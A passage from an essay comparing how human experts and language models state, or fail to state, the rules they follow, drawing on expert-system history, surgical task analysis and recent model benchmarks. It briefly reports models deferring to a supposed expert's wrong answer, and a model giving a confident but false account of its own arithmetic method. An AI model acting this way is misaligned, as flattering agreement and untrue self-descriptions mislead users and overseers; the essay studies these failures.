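The argument from cognitive science therefore needs more support before anyone can apply it to models. A model with one set of weights could still have two systems, since different parts of a network could specialise, and a brain is also a single organ. H.M.'s case was persuasive because surgery damaged one kind of learning much more than the other. A similar result for a model would be damage that removed its knowledge of facts and spared its skills, or the reverse.

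Some evidence that models learn facts and methods differently comes from their training data. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as how tall the highest mountain is, and 40 questions requiring step-by-step mathematics. They then ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each response.

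The direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the response changes. Doing that millions of times would take too much computation. Ruis and colleagues instead used the derivatives of the model's training objective to estimate how much the probability of the response would change if a document had slightly more weight in training.

The answer to a factual question appeared somewhere in the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of the questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4 percent and zero, even though many of the intermediate answers occurred elsewhere in the 5 million documents.

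A document that influenced a model's answer to one mathematical question also tended to influence its answers to others of the same type with different numbers. Documents showing how to calculate the slope of a line ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the smaller model's 20 slope questions and for all 20 of the larger model's. Control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly didn't show this pattern. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying procedures learned from many documents rather than retrieving worked answers.

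The study's 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it, though Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also left out later training and held the attention mechanism fixed. Because they traced the written working along with the answer, we can infer little from the results about sums that a model does in a single forward pass.

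"Procedural" also has a different meaning here than in H.M.'s case. One of the influential documents was a short program that calculates a slope by dividing the difference in *y* by the difference in *x*. For a human reader, that is a description of a task, which belongs in declarative memory. Ruis and colleagues found a difference between learning an answer and learning a method, but people had written down many of those methods.

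*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to skill without facts. Researchers first trained small models on sequences generated by simple algorithms, which contain no information about the world. Different algorithms improved different reasoning skills, and the useful structure was often in the attention layers but sometimes in the MLPs. So a network can acquire the beginnings of a skill before it has any facts to state, and parts of it can specialise. But this specialisation separated skills from each other, not from facts, and the MLPs that held some of these skills are the same kind of component that Meng and colleagues edited to change where a model located the Eiffel Tower.

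## What expert-system builders learned from questioning experts

By the late 1960s, computer scientists were writing specialists' skills as rules that a program could follow. Unlike the psychologists, they could test an expert's description by running the program. If the description left something out, the program often gave a wrong answer.

An expert system is a program of this kind. It has a knowledge base, usually a set of if-then rules obtained from a specialist, and an inference engine that applies the rules to a case. MYCIN, built at Stanford, diagnosed blood infections and meningitis and recommended drugs. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, gives an example of one of its rules, number 543. In slightly simplified form, it reads:

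*If the infection is meningitis, and there is only circumstantial evidence, and the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, then there is evidence that the cause is* E. coli *(0.4),* Klebsiella *(0.2) or* Pseudomonas.

The numbers are certainty factors, which measure how strongly the evidence supports each organism. Suppose MYCIN has already established the first three conditions for a patient called J. Smith. It works backwards from the fourth, looking for rules about corticosteroids. It finds one rule that a patient who isn't immunosuppressed hasn't received them, and another that a patient who isn't a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences) isn't immunosuppressed. So MYCIN asks whether Smith is a compromised host. If the user answers no, it concludes that Smith hasn't received steroids, and rule 543 doesn't apply.

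If Smith is on steroids, rule 543 gives *E. coli* a certainty factor of 0.4. If Smith is also an alcoholic over 17, rule 535 gives it a factor of 0.2. MYCIN combines two supporting factors *a* and *b* as *a* + *b* − *ab*, so the combined factor for *E. coli* is 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.52.

MYCIN's advice compared well with that of specialists. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared its prescriptions for ten difficult meningitis cases with those of five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, and with the treatment each patient actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions rated the prescriptions without knowing who wrote them, or that one prescriber was a program. They found 65 percent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5 percent for the five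 faculty members and 30 percent for the student.

Ten cases is a small sample, and the best faculty member scored 62.5 percent, so this doesn't show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. But it was at least in the same range. (The rules didn't all come from asking experts, either. MYCIN's builders also used published cases and hundreds of hospital records.)

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

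Getting the rules was the slow part of building an expert system. Edward Feigenbaum, who worked on several of Stanford's expert systems, thought their power came mainly from the specialist's knowledge and secondarily from their methods of inference. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) called acquiring this knowledge "the bottleneck problem", which became known as the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck".

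Expert-system builders usually assumed that the knowledge they needed existed and that an expert could put it into words for a "knowledge engineer", who would turn it into rules. *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge* (Stefik and Conway, 1982) discusses what to do when these assumptions aren't justified. Feigenbaum had already written that much of what experts know is private because they are unable to share it, not because they are unwilling. This is close to Polanyi's view of tacit knowledge.

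Knowledge engineers often complained that experts who were asked for rules gave textbook ones, and that exceptions emerged only when a case went wrong. To get around this, the engineers who built PUFF, a system for interpreting breathing tests, worked through 100 cases with a lung specialist, wrote down the rules that emerged, and ran them on further cases. The specialist was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated by the gaps, and by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the rules. PUFF had 55 rules, and Feigenbaum reports that no medical textbook recorded them. On 150 new cases, it agreed with the expert about 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and how close a match the engineers required. The work took less than 50 hours of the expert's time, which Feigenbaum considered surprisingly fast.

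TEIRESIAS, a program by Randall Davis, helped experts correct MYCIN's rules. When an expert disagreed with a diagnosis, TEIRESIAS went back through the steps behind it with the expert until they reached one that seemed wrong. The expert changed the rule used in that step or added another, and the program ran the case again.

This works because experts find it easier to say what is wrong with one step in one case than to state a general rule. The method doesn't require them to know how they reach their own diagnoses. A doctor can see that a conclusion is wrong and suggest a rule that would prevent it, even if that rule played no part in the doctor's own thinking. So the engineers ended up with a description of the task, which may or may not have been a good description of how the expert reasoned.

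### Counting the steps that experts leave out

Later researchers measured how much experts omit, often by studying surgeons, who teach partly by talking through what they do. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three expert surgeons performing a colonoscopy in front of junior residents. They told the surgeons to think aloud and to describe every step and decision as thoroughly as they could. Afterwards they interviewed each surgeon using cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding out what people notice and decide during a task. The interviewer went through the film and asked probing questions, and the answers went into a checklist of 26 steps and a separate list of decisions. (The article gives the number of decisions as both 14 and 16.)

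The most thorough surgeon explained how to do 50 percent of the steps and mentioned 43 percent of the decisions. The others explained how to do 30 and 26 percent of the steps, and mentioned 25 and 38 percent of the decisions. They did better at saying what to do, scoring from 46 to 61 percent. But a resident who is told to get the scope past a bend in the colon still doesn't know how to do it.

Sullivan and colleagues explain this by saying that expertise becomes automatic, so that experts have "literally lost access" to what they do. This seems too strong, because the checklist came from interviews with the same three surgeons. At least one of them must have been able to state each missing step when asked the right question. Surgeons can surely recall some of the steps consciously, such as obtaining the patient's consent and lubricating the scope, and might leave them out because they are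 obvious.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the neck. Three more surgeons helped the researchers list the steps. While teaching, the experts left out 51 percent of the actions and 73 percent of the decisions, and they explained how to do an action only 13 percent of the time. In later interviews, they described 44 percent of all the steps without prompting and 66 percent with it.

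Experts know quite a lot that they could say but don't, and a good interviewer can get some of it. This gives intellectualists some support, because a surgeon who names a step when prompted probably knew it all along. But even after prompting, the surgeons still left out a third of the listed steps, and these studies don't show whether they knew those steps in some form they couldn't state or did the operation a little differently.

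Other methods of cognitive task analysis include watching people work and reviewing critical incidents, as *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* explains. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that cognitive task analysis takes 30 to 35 hours of effort for each hour of expertise. The benefit can be large, but its size is uncertain. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) found that surgeons who described an emergency artery procedure unaided omitted nearly 70 percent of the necessary decisions, and that cognitive task analysis gave a description about 70 percent more complete and accurate. However, only one surgeon was interviewed using cognitive task analysis, and that surgeon may have been unusually good at explaining.

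### Learning rules from what experts decide

Some knowledge engineers stopped asking experts for rules and asked for comparisons instead. They used repertory grids, which the psychologist George Kelly had devised in the 1950s to study how people see those around them. The interviewer names three things, such as three plant diseases, and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. The expert might say that two of them leave mould on the leaves. That trait becomes one row of the grid, and the expert rates all the other diseases on it. After enough rows, a program can look for ratings that tend to occur together and suggest rules. A grid brings out distinctions that an expert might never volunteer, but it doesn't record the order of steps, so it suits diagnosis better than procedures such as surgery.

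Rule induction requires even less of the expert, who only has to decide cases. A program then looks for rules that fit those decisions. J. Ross Quinlan developed one of the best-known methods, ID3, after the British AI researcher Donald Michie challenged him to find rules for a chess endgame, a rook against a knight. Michie promoted induction as a way around the bottleneck, since experts are generally better at making decisions than at explaining them.

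ID3 builds a tree of questions, and at each point it picks the question that removes the most uncertainty. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

*H = −Σ p log₂ p*

Here *p* is the share of cases in each category. Suppose a plant pathologist has diagnosed eight soybean plants, four with downy mildew and four with powdery mildew. Each share is one half, so the entropy is 1 bit. If grouping the plants by which side of the leaf has mildew separates the two diseases perfectly, the entropy falls to 0. If grouping them by early leaf loss gives an even mix of diseases in both groups, the entropy is still 1 bit, so ID3 tests the leaf surface first. When a test doesn't fully separate the categories, ID3 repeats the calculation within each group that is still mixed.

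The most famous comparison between the two ways of getting rules was also about soybeans. In *Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples*, first published in 1980, Michalski and Chilausky (1999) complained that existing methods relied entirely on writing down experts' knowledge directly, which took a lot of time and effort. They compared this with induction, using a program called AQ11 rather than ID3.

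*A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) gives results on 340 cases for a system that contained two sets of rules. One set came from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they made diagnoses. A program induced the other from several hundred plants that pathologists had diagnosed.

| | Rules stated by experts | Rules induced from cases |
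|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct diagnosis among those offered | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |

The experts' rules usually included the right disease but were much worse at ranking it first. Part of the reason may be how the researchers turned the descriptions into numbers. They gave the important signs of a disease 80 percent of the weight and the confirmatory signs 20 percent, and averaged the signs within each group. In one of their examples, a plant has mildew on the upper surface of its leaves, a sign of powdery mildew. The plant has all the important signs of that disease and one of the two confirmatory ones, so powdery mildew scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Downy mildew grows on the lower surface, but it still scores 0.79 because the plant has nearly all its other signs, and the system offers it as an alternative diagnosis. A pathologist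 would presumably give more weight to which side of the leaf the mildew is on.

This can't be the whole explanation, since the induced rules also used averages and still did well. Those rules came from the pathologists' own diagnoses, and people had chosen the 41 features that the rules could mention, so their success doesn't show that the computer knew more about soybeans than the pathologists did. It shows that the pathologists' diagnoses were a better source of rules than what they said about how to diagnose.

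Induction worked elsewhere too. Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues (1986) report in *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15* that induced rules matched the accuracy of human experts in three areas of medicine. META-DENDRAL, another Stanford program, used recorded data rather than an expert's decisions to learn how molecules break up in a mass spectrometer. Feigenbaum reports that in some tests it recreated rules that chemists had supplied earlier.

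A rule that fits someone's decisions isn't necessarily the rule they use. One of the induced conditions for diagnosing purple seed stain, a disease that turns soybeans purple, includes purple seeds, but also normal plant height and leaf spots without yellow halos. A pathologist probably diagnoses it from the seeds alone.

### Why MYCIN was a poor teacher

Clancey used a program called GUIDON to try to teach students from the rules in MYCIN. Even if the rules were enough to diagnose meningitis, he found that they left out much of what a student needs.

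When MYCIN asked a question, the user could ask why and see the rule it was trying to apply, then keep asking why until the answer reached the main goal. These explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful, because they showed the rule the program was running. But a student couldn't learn from them why MYCIN asked about steroids after alcoholism. It did so because rule 535 has a lower number than rule 543, and the rules were simply numbered in the order people had entered them.

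The order of clauses in a rule sometimes mattered. Rule authors put "the infection is meningitis" before "the meningitis is bacterial" so that MYCIN would settle the general question first, but they didn't write this sensible strategy into the rules. Rule 535 requires the patient to be over 17 because its author didn't want MYCIN to ask whether a child was an alcoholic. In the rule, the age requirement looks just like a medical fact about the infection.

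The rules also contained no reasons. MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug deposits in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows this reason also knows when to break the rule, since a child with a possibly fatal infection may need the drug anyway. MYCIN could apply the rule but lacked the information to work out the exception.

MYCIN described its own steps correctly but didn't give a student much to learn from. Claude has nearly the opposite problem with addition, because a child could learn from its explanation, but the explanation is false as a description of Claude's own method. Clancey distinguishes more generally between teaching someone how to do a task and explaining how one did it.

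The missing strategy had to come from the doctors. When Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, with the strategy written out separately, they needed many hours with the original authors to untangle the rules. When doctors were asked to justify rules they believed and followed, they often couldn't, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they had consciously taken. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) later called such explanations "post-hoc design rationales". They help people understand why someone wrote a rule and how to improve it, but they don't prove that the rule is correct.

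### Whether experts use rules at all

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, thought that experts find it so hard to state their rules because they don't have any. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), they describe five stages of acquiring a skill, from novice to expert. A novice driver changes gear at a certain speed because an instructor said to. With experience, the driver starts to recognise whole situations, and an expert simply sees what to do, based on similar situations that went well or badly before. If a knowledge engineer insists on rules, the expert has to think like a beginner again and recite rules that he no longer uses. An expert system built from those rules would be competent at best.

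In an experiment, the brothers also had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, add up numbers he heard at about one per second while playing at five seconds a move. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, although the arithmetic should have left him little room for conscious analysis.

The standard reply is that the rules are still there, but compiled. A compiler turns a readable program into code that runs fast and is very hard to read. In the psychologist John Anderson's theory, practice similarly turns facts into procedures that people can carry out without recalling the facts. Kaplan could then have been using rules without being aware of them. Sullivan and colleagues explain their surgeons' omissions in roughly the same way.

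Clancey points out that "compiled" can mean more than one thing, and he thinks MYCIN's rules were mostly not compiled in the sense that an expert once reasoned through every step and then combined them. The steps between tetracycline and black teeth are the same for every child, so a doctor doesn't need to go through them and may never have done so. On this view, expert rules are efficient habits that developed around ordinary problems, and an expert asked for the missing steps may be constructing the argument for the first time.

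The evidence doesn't show which side is right. Both would expect experts to leave out steps. MYCIN's ratings count against the claim that rules can't get beyond competence, at least for a narrow task, though the Dreyfuses could reply that a doctor had already examined the patient and written up the findings. The soybean results don't help much either. Rules that fit 97.6 percent of the diagnoses show that the pathologists' decisions follow a pattern, but decisions made by comparing each plant with remembered plants would follow a pattern too.

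Deciding whether an expert has compiled a rule would take evidence about causes. If the rule has been compiled, a mechanism should produce all the decisions it covers, as Davies's account of tacit knowledge requires. Nobody could look for such a mechanism in a plant pathologist. The small network that learned modular addition shows that one can exist in a system that nobody taught any rules, so the Dreyfuses were wrong if they thought that skill learned from examples can't be rule-like inside. But they may be right about people, and language models may well have some skills that are rule-like inside and others that aren't.

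### A language model as the expert

An engineer who wants to learn from a language model has large advantages over one who has to interview a surgeon. PUFF's engineers had less than 50 hours with their specialist, and Yu and colleagues used only ten cases because they couldn't ask the evaluators to read more. A model can work through a hundred thousand cases, including versions of the same case with one detail changed at a time, and it can start each one with no memory of the others. Researchers can also record and alter what happens inside the model. They have already taught chess grandmasters concepts found inside AlphaZero, a program that can't describe its play.

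Interviewing works on people partly because of how they learned, and a model may have learned differently. A surgeon learned the operation step by step as a student, often in words, so a patient interviewer has some hope of recovering steps that have since become automatic. If Anthropic is right about how Claude learned to add in its head, Claude never went through such a stage. An interviewer who keeps asking it for the missing steps may only get more details of the method taught in school.

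It is also harder to tell when a model is making up its reasons than when an expert is. Clancey noticed that the doctors' justifications were slow and hesitant, and concluded that the doctors weren't describing steps they had consciously followed. Claude's false account of carrying the 1 showed no such hesitation.

Case-by-case correction worked with PUFF because the specialist could see that a diagnosis was wrong and had no reason to pretend otherwise. But the models in Eftekharizadeh's experiment often gave a wrong answer just because an expert had supposedly chosen it. An engineer who suggests a rule to such a model may get agreement without learning anything about how it works.

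Induction depends much less on the model's explanations, so it should transfer better to language models. Engineers can collect as many of the model's decisions as they like and fit rules to them. They would still face the problem of purple seed stain, where a rule fits the decisions but may not be what produces them. No one could investigate this further with the pathologists, but in a model researchers can try to find the internal activity that represents plant height, change it, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

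## Behavioural tests that compare what models do with the rules they state

Researchers can score a model's performance and its stated rule separately, much as Berry and Broadbent scored players of the sugar factory game on how well they controlled the factory and how well they answered a questionnaire. Researchers have found some models that follow rules they can't state and others that state rules they fail to follow. But in most of these experiments, one test was much harder than the other, and the models tended to fail the harder one.

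### Reading a four-cell table

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 sorting tasks, each with its own hidden rule, such as "the list contains an animal". The model sees some labelled examples, sorts new lists, and then states the rule. Here are some invented results:

| | States the rule | Doesn't state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts correctly | 40 | 45 |
| Doesn't sort correctly | 3 | 12 |

The model sorts correctly in 85 tasks but states the rule in 43. In 45 tasks it sorts correctly without stating the rule, which looks like knowledge-how without knowledge-that.

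But sorting and stating could draw on exactly the same knowledge, with stating just requiring more of it. A model with a rough grasp of a rule would then sort well and describe the rule badly, and it would hardly ever state a rule that it couldn't sort by. This would produce a table much like the one above, with 45 tasks where the model only sorts well and 3 where it only states the rule, so the table doesn't show that the two abilities rely on separate knowledge.

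A large gap in both directions would be harder to explain this way. Careless mistakes could account for 3 tasks in which the model stated the rule but failed to sort, but if there were 30, stating couldn't simply be the harder test. The tester could also make stating easier, by offering two rules to choose from, or make sorting harder. If the gap then reversed, it probably had more to do with the questions than with two kinds of knowledge.

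The totals alone, 85 and 43, don't show how many tasks there are in which the model states the rule but can't sort by it. The number could be anywhere from 0 to 15.

### Rules that models follow but can't state

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) describes an early experiment, now mostly of historical interest. Its dataset, ArticulateRules, consists of strings of five words or digits, labelled "True" if they follow a simple rule, such as containing the word "lizard". A model sees labelled examples and labels a new string. Some new strings are altered, for instance by changing "paris" to "parisian", to check that the model has learned the intended rule and not a looser one. Given similar examples, the model must also pick the rule from two options or write it out.

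These are the results for the three rules that each model applied best:

| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels ordinary strings correctly | 99% | 100% |
| Labels awkward strings correctly | 90% | 93% |
| Picks the right rule from two | 45% | 100% |
| Writes out the right rule | 7% | 72% |

Writing out a rule is harder than answering true or false, where a guess is right half the time. That could explain GPT-4's gap, which disappeared when it had two rules to choose from. It doesn't explain GPT-3's gap as easily, because a guess between two rules is also right half the time, and GPT-3 still did no better than guessing.

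Sherburn and colleagues then trained GPT-3 until it labelled over 90 percent of both kinds of string correctly for ten rules. When they asked it to write out the rules, none of its 200 attempts was correct. Further training on correct explanations of other rules hardly helped, and it still scored zero on seven of the ten. The gap between GPT-3's skill at labelling and its ability to state the rules may come partly from the first round of training, which rewarded it only for producing labels and could have made it worse at writing anything else. GPT-3 had also never been trained to follow instructions, which Sherburn and colleagues think explains some, but not all, of its difference from GPT-4.

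Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models on HERO'S JOURNEY, a text-based adventure game. A warrior has to defeat a guardian, and the right weapon depends on the guardian's class and role under a rule the game never states. In the "override" task, for example, the guardian's class determines the size of the weapon, except that a chirurgeon (an old word for a surgeon) always requires a "great" one. Before playing, the model reads records of earlier adventures that contain enough information to work out the rule. Four of the eight tasks involve choosing weapons, and the other four involve extra steps, such as whether to drink a potion before or after buying the weapon.

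The score for playing is the success rate multiplied by efficiency, which is

*efficiency = (n/t − 1) / (n − 1)*

where *n* is the number of options and *t* is the number of attempts the model used. With five options, success on the first attempt scores 1, on the third about 0.17 and on the fifth 0. (The paper's own example gives 0.42 for the third attempt, apparently by leaving out the first "− 1".) The model also describes the rule in its own words, and another model marks the description. Rescaled, these marks run from 0 to 1.

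On the override task, Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 0.60 for playing and 0 for stating the rule. Seven people who tried the game averaged 0.78 for playing and 1 for stating the rule. Across all models and tasks, better statements still tended to go with better play, but the correlation was weaker than for people (0.54 compared with 0.85).

Zheng and colleagues suggest that models that play well without stating the rule may be copying from the records. If the records mention three weapons and one of them is right, a model that picks one at random will succeed a third of the time without any rule. To test this, they varied how many of the relevant records GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B could see. A model that works out the rule should improve until the records are sufficient to identify the rule, and then level off. Scores roughly followed this pattern in four of the tasks. But in one of the weapon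 tasks, scores were highest when the records were incomplete and then fell, closely matching the scores that random copying would produce.

Copying is a convincing explanation for the results on that task, but not yet for Gemini's. Zheng and colleagues chose the two models because they could at least partly state the rules, so the experiment left out the models with the widest gap between what they do and the rules they state. On the override task, where Gemini did well, both tested models improved as the rule became identifiable.

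Trial and error probably explains some of the other results. A player who tries three options in random order scores 1, 0.25 or 0, which averages about 0.42. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.42 on a three-option task and 0 for stating the rule. On the override task, which has four options, the same strategy averages 0.36, so Gemini's 0.60 beat it by 0.24. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't fully rule out trial and error. Since "skill" means reliable success, some of the models that couldn't state the rule didn't have much skill either.

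### Rules that models state but don't follow

The opposite gap, where a model can state a rule but fails to follow it, appears when the rule is easy to state. In *ICLWorld*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 110 tasks on a computer and 50 with a simulated robot, each with an arbitrary rule. One rule, for instance, is to rewrite messages to customers with the first letter in lower case and the rest in capitals. The agent reads the rule or watches a video of someone following it. Before acting, it answers a multiple-choice question about the rule in a separate branch of the conversation, so that its answer can't affect what it does. A program then checks whether the agent reached the goal while following the rule.

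Liu and colleagues compared three models' answers with their runs on 54 of the tasks, using video rules. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3 percent of the questions about computer tasks correctly but completed only 57.7 percent of the runs. For robot tasks, the figures were 98.0 and 19.6 percent. GLM-5.3-Flash answered every robot question correctly but completed only 5.9 percent of the robot runs. Depending on the model, the agent identified the rule but failed the run in 53 to 69 percent of cases, and it succeeded after a wrong answer in at most 6 percent.

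This is the reverse of the invented table, and it has the same problem. Picking a rule from a list is much easier than making a robot arm carry it out. In one run, GPT-6 Astra had to load four blocks into a box in a certain order of colours. It answered the question correctly and picked up the right block first, but couldn't get it to settle into place and gave up after several attempts. It had the order right but couldn't put a block into the box, which the rule didn't cover. In the main experiment, only about 15 percent of its failed robot runs earned any partial credit, so most of them failed before reaching one milestone.

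The gap can almost disappear when a rule is easy to carry out. In *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026), models had to infer a visual concept from a few examples. In a version that used text instead of images, ten of the models scored only 0.46 to 0.69, but all but one of the models scored at least 0.98 when given the rule to apply.

Multiple choice also makes stating a rule easier, because the agent only has to recognise it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that models are better at judging whether an item is acceptable than at listing the acceptable items. On one of the simpler task types, with reasoning turned off, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower on listing than on judging, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.08 lower. If the agents in ICLWorld had had to write out each rule, they would probably have done worse on the questions, which would have narrowed the gap.

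A comparison between rules gives better evidence that agents sometimes fail to apply what they know. Each ICLWorld task comes in three versions with the same goal and starting point but different rules. GPT-6 Astra completed 49, 49 and 76 percent of computer tasks under the three versions, but only 38 percent under all three. Some drop was inevitable because an agent has three chances to fail, but the rules themselves also seem to matter. When labelling the difficulty of programming problems, models followed a rule based on the number of examples on the screen more often than one based on whether the problem's ID was odd or even, though both rules are easy to carry out. An agent that can identify an unusual rule but falls back on a more natural one is quite like Ryle's chess pupil, who knew the maxims but still played badly.

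Testing both stated and applied knowledge with short questions also avoids the problem of long, difficult runs. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) asked models what characters in stories know or believe. On one benchmark, a Llama model recognised the characters' mental states 99.4 percent of the time, but got only 27.5 percent of the questions right when it had to use those states to predict or judge behaviour. Poor control of a robot arm can't explain this gap. On a second benchmark, though, the gaps were at most 8.5 percentage points, and on a third a Qwen model did 7.3 points better on the applied questions.

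Singh (2026), in *Scaffolding the Strategist*, invokes Ryle explicitly. The test uses Hotelling's model of competition, in which two cafés choose where to open and what to charge, and customers go wherever the price plus the inconvenience of walking is lowest. In three of the eight questions, the language model must infer something hidden, such as a rival's costs. GPT-5.2 judged separately whether each response to these questions identified the right principle and whether it applied that principle correctly.

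Singh collected 27 responses to these questions from each of two small models under each set of instructions. With no special instructions, GPT-4.1-mini identified the right principle in 29.6 percent of responses and never applied it correctly. GPT-5-mini identified it in 37.0 percent and applied it correctly in 18.5 percent. Singh considers GPT-4.1-mini's results consistent with Ryle's distinction. They are also consistent with GPT-4.1-mini being bad at algebra, since applying a principle takes several steps of calculation and naming it takes only a sentence.

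Singh then told the models to state the principles first, make predictions from them and only then decide. Under these instructions, GPT-5-mini scored 25.9 percent on both measures, and Singh concludes that the gap closed completely. But the same table still lists a gap of 14.8 percent, which most likely counts the responses that identified the right principle but applied it wrongly. If so, seven responses identified the principle and seven applied one correctly, but only three did both. The equal scores would then hide four responses that only identified the principle and four that only applied one correctly, though these numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

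### Potemkin understanding

A definition is another easy way to state a rule. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, which it did correctly. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, but recognised the mistake when asked. They call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors.

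Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to catch the mistake. They call a minimal set of such questions a "keystone". Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks every possible example or definition as valid or invalid, and *f\** is the correct interpretation. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if any human interpretation that agrees with *f\** on *S* agrees with it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with *f\** on the keystone but not everywhere.

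Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to apply them. The definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, the models still failed 40 percent of the time to produce an example that met certain constraints, and 40 percent of the time to edit one as asked. They were wrong about 28 percent of the time when judging whether something was an example, which is reported as a 55 percent failure rate because the scale sets guessing at 100 percent.

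*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions without understanding them, that there was no human baseline, and that the scaling makes the failure rates look worse. The post halves all the failure rates to undo the scaling, but according to the original table's caption, only the rates for judging examples were scaled. The post still accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and guesses that people would fail less often.

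Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this. When they required a model to judge several examples correctly as well as give the definition, its performance on further examples improved only modestly. They also argue that the tasks weren't too hard, and show mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. But picking out such mistakes doesn't replace testing people on the same tasks. The post is right that a definition is a poor keystone, especially for models, which are trained on an enormous number of definitions.

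Another of their tests doesn't depend on a comparison with people. They asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time, while the reasoning model o3-mini did so less than 2 percent of the time. Reasoning may not solve the problem, though, because o3-mini still gave an unexpected grade about a third of the time when it graded answers it had written to new questions, some of them deliberately wrong. All these models are old now, and newer ones may well do better.

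### Several rules can fit the same behaviour

Sherburn and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if it accurately describes what the model does across a wide enough range of inputs. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 would meet that standard, because the school method and Claude's two paths give the same answer for every sum that Claude gets right. A behavioural test would therefore accept a self-description that is very probably false.

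The same problem arises outside addition. Sherburn and colleagues point out that a model whose answers all fit the rule "contains the word 'lizard'" could be using the rule "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word that never comes up. HERO'S JOURNEY reduces the problem by making sure that the records contain enough evidence to work out the intended rule, but a model may still have chosen its weapon in some other way.

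A model can also state the right rule without describing its own method. In ArticulateRules, the model can still see the labelled examples when it states the rule, so it can work the rule out from them as an outside observer could. To rule this out, a test must check whether the model has privileged access, meaning access to facts about itself that an outside observer couldn't get from the same behaviour.

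Behavioural tests are more useful for showing that a self-description is false than for confirming that it is true. If a model's stated rule is to sort by the first word, but changing that word never affects its answers, the description is false. Mistakes can also help distinguish methods that give the same correct answers. A model that fails to carry when it adds 36 and 59 will answer 85, whereas one that wrongly estimates the rough size of the total might answer 105 as easily as 85. Mistakes can't be compared in this way if a model always gets such sums right.

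## Tests of whether self-reports draw on the process they describe

Suppose a language model recommends one flat over another and says that price mattered most. Even if this is true, it could be a guess, because price matters to most people who choose flats. This model or a different one could give the same reason without any information about how the choice was made. The outside observers in Nisbett and Wilson's work guessed other people's reasons in much the same way.

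*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to explain privileged access in people. A person knows that she is hungry without observing her own behaviour, while others have to rely on what she says and does. To test whether a model has similar access, researchers can ask it about itself and ask another model with the same evidence the same question. If the other model does just as well, the first model's accuracy is not evidence of privileged access.

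*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) sets a demanding version of this test, in which the other model is stronger and has the first model's training data. The self-report "I am GPT-4o" would probably fail, because the training data or the prompt usually contains the model's name. "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" would fail if the training data included a lot of negative feedback on multiplication, since another model could draw the same conclusion from that data.

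Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, add that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. Some limit like this seems necessary, because an outsider with unlimited time could record everything that happens in the network and work out the model's internal states.

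By this standard, the model that inferred its own temperature in Comșa and Shanahan's study may not have been introspecting. The temperature influenced its report only through the text it had written, and erratic text suggests a high temperature to any reader. Song and colleagues found that models were no better at inferring their own temperature than at inferring that of other models.

### Predicting one's own answers

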